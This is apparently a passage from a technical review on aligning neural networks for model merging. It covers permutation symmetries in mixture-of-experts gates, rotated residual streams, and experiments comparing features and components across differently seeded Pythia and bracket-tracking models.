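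Li and Shen kept the feed-forward neurons and attention heads in the order that weight matching gave them. When they allowed these permutations to change, no pair changed and the barrier stayed the same. They also describe learning the permutations as inefficient and hard to optimise, so the lack of change is weak evidence that the pairs are right. Their ablations remove the maps inside attention, which raises the barrier for ViT-Base from 0.82 to 1.48, but do not scramble the feed-forward pairing.

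### Mixtures of experts

Some transformers replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output. In a sparse version, only the few experts with the highest gate scores process a given token. Matching these transformers requires matching both the experts and the neurons inside each expert, because both can come in any order.

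Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, study symmetries at the level of whole experts. The gate gives expert i the score W_i·x + b_i, and softmax turns the scores into weights on the experts' outputs. Reordering the experts together with their scores leaves the model's output unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every W_i and the same number to every b_i, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases such as identical experts, the gate has no other symmetries when every expert contributes. They prove a similar result for sparse gates that select at least two experts.

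Only the reordering matters for merging. If all of B's gate weights contain an extra vector c, the merged network's gate weights contain c/2, which again shifts every score equally. This agrees with Tran and colleagues' observation that permutations are enough to connect these networks. They matched experts by their weights and reported low-loss straight paths across several datasets for dense gates, sparse gates and designs with one or more shared experts.

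An expert contains many neurons, so two matched experts could handle the same inputs in the same way while dividing the work differently among their neurons, just as two layers can. Tran and colleagues' theorems treat each expert as a black box, so they don't apply to the neurons inside.

Sparse gates make it harder to compare experts by their responses. Training does not constrain an expert's output on tokens that the gate sends elsewhere, because that output has no effect. Two experts with the same role may therefore respond quite differently to a random sample of tokens. A fair comparison would use only tokens that reach both experts.

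### What a rotated residual stream means for neurons

If two models' residual streams differ by a rotation, neurons that correspond perfectly can have dissimilar weights. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and a feed-forward neuron in A reads the first, with incoming weights (1, 0). If B's stream is A's rotated by 90 degrees, the same neuron in B has incoming weights (0, 1). The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, although the neurons respond identically to every input. Rotating B's weights back makes the similarity 1.

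The need for a rotation is therefore not evidence against matching feed-forward neurons one to one. If the residual streams agree after rotation, they correspond at the level of the layer, but the feed-forward neurons may or may not correspond individually. Correlating the neurons' activations can test this without finding the rotation. The barriers reported by Theus and colleagues and by Li and Shen do not measure whether the neurons correspond.

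McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the rotations directly in nine 70-million-weight Pythia models trained from different seeds. For each pair of streams, he fitted the rotation that brought their activations closest together. Its distance from the identity matrix, which would leave every coordinate in place, was 31.99, almost exactly the 32.00 expected of a random rotation. The nearest permutation was only about 7% closer, also as expected by chance, so permuting the coordinates could not have aligned these streams.

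The best-fitting rotation between two unrelated streams would also look random, so the evidence for correspondence has to come from what the rotation restores. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. It was trained on one seed, and its reconstructions of the other seeds' activations were mostly worse than predicting the mean. After the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

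That figure overstates how well individual features match. In a much smaller transformer trained to track brackets, McCann's autoencoders also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so a high score requires little more than similarity in those two statistics. When he compared how strongly each feature fired on the same text in different Pythia seeds, the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Many features therefore match only loosely, even though the streams correspond in their main directions.

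McCann's bracket-tracking networks also allow a limited test of whether matched components play the same role. He aligned the networks by rotating their streams and reordering their heads and neurons, then removed ten components, such as attention heads, one at a time. The effects in one network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks shared their input and output weights and behaved almost identically. The alignment search may have missed better matches, and these components are larger than neurons. Still, networks can evidently compute nearly the same function and have streams that a rotation can align, yet rely on their matched parts to different degrees.
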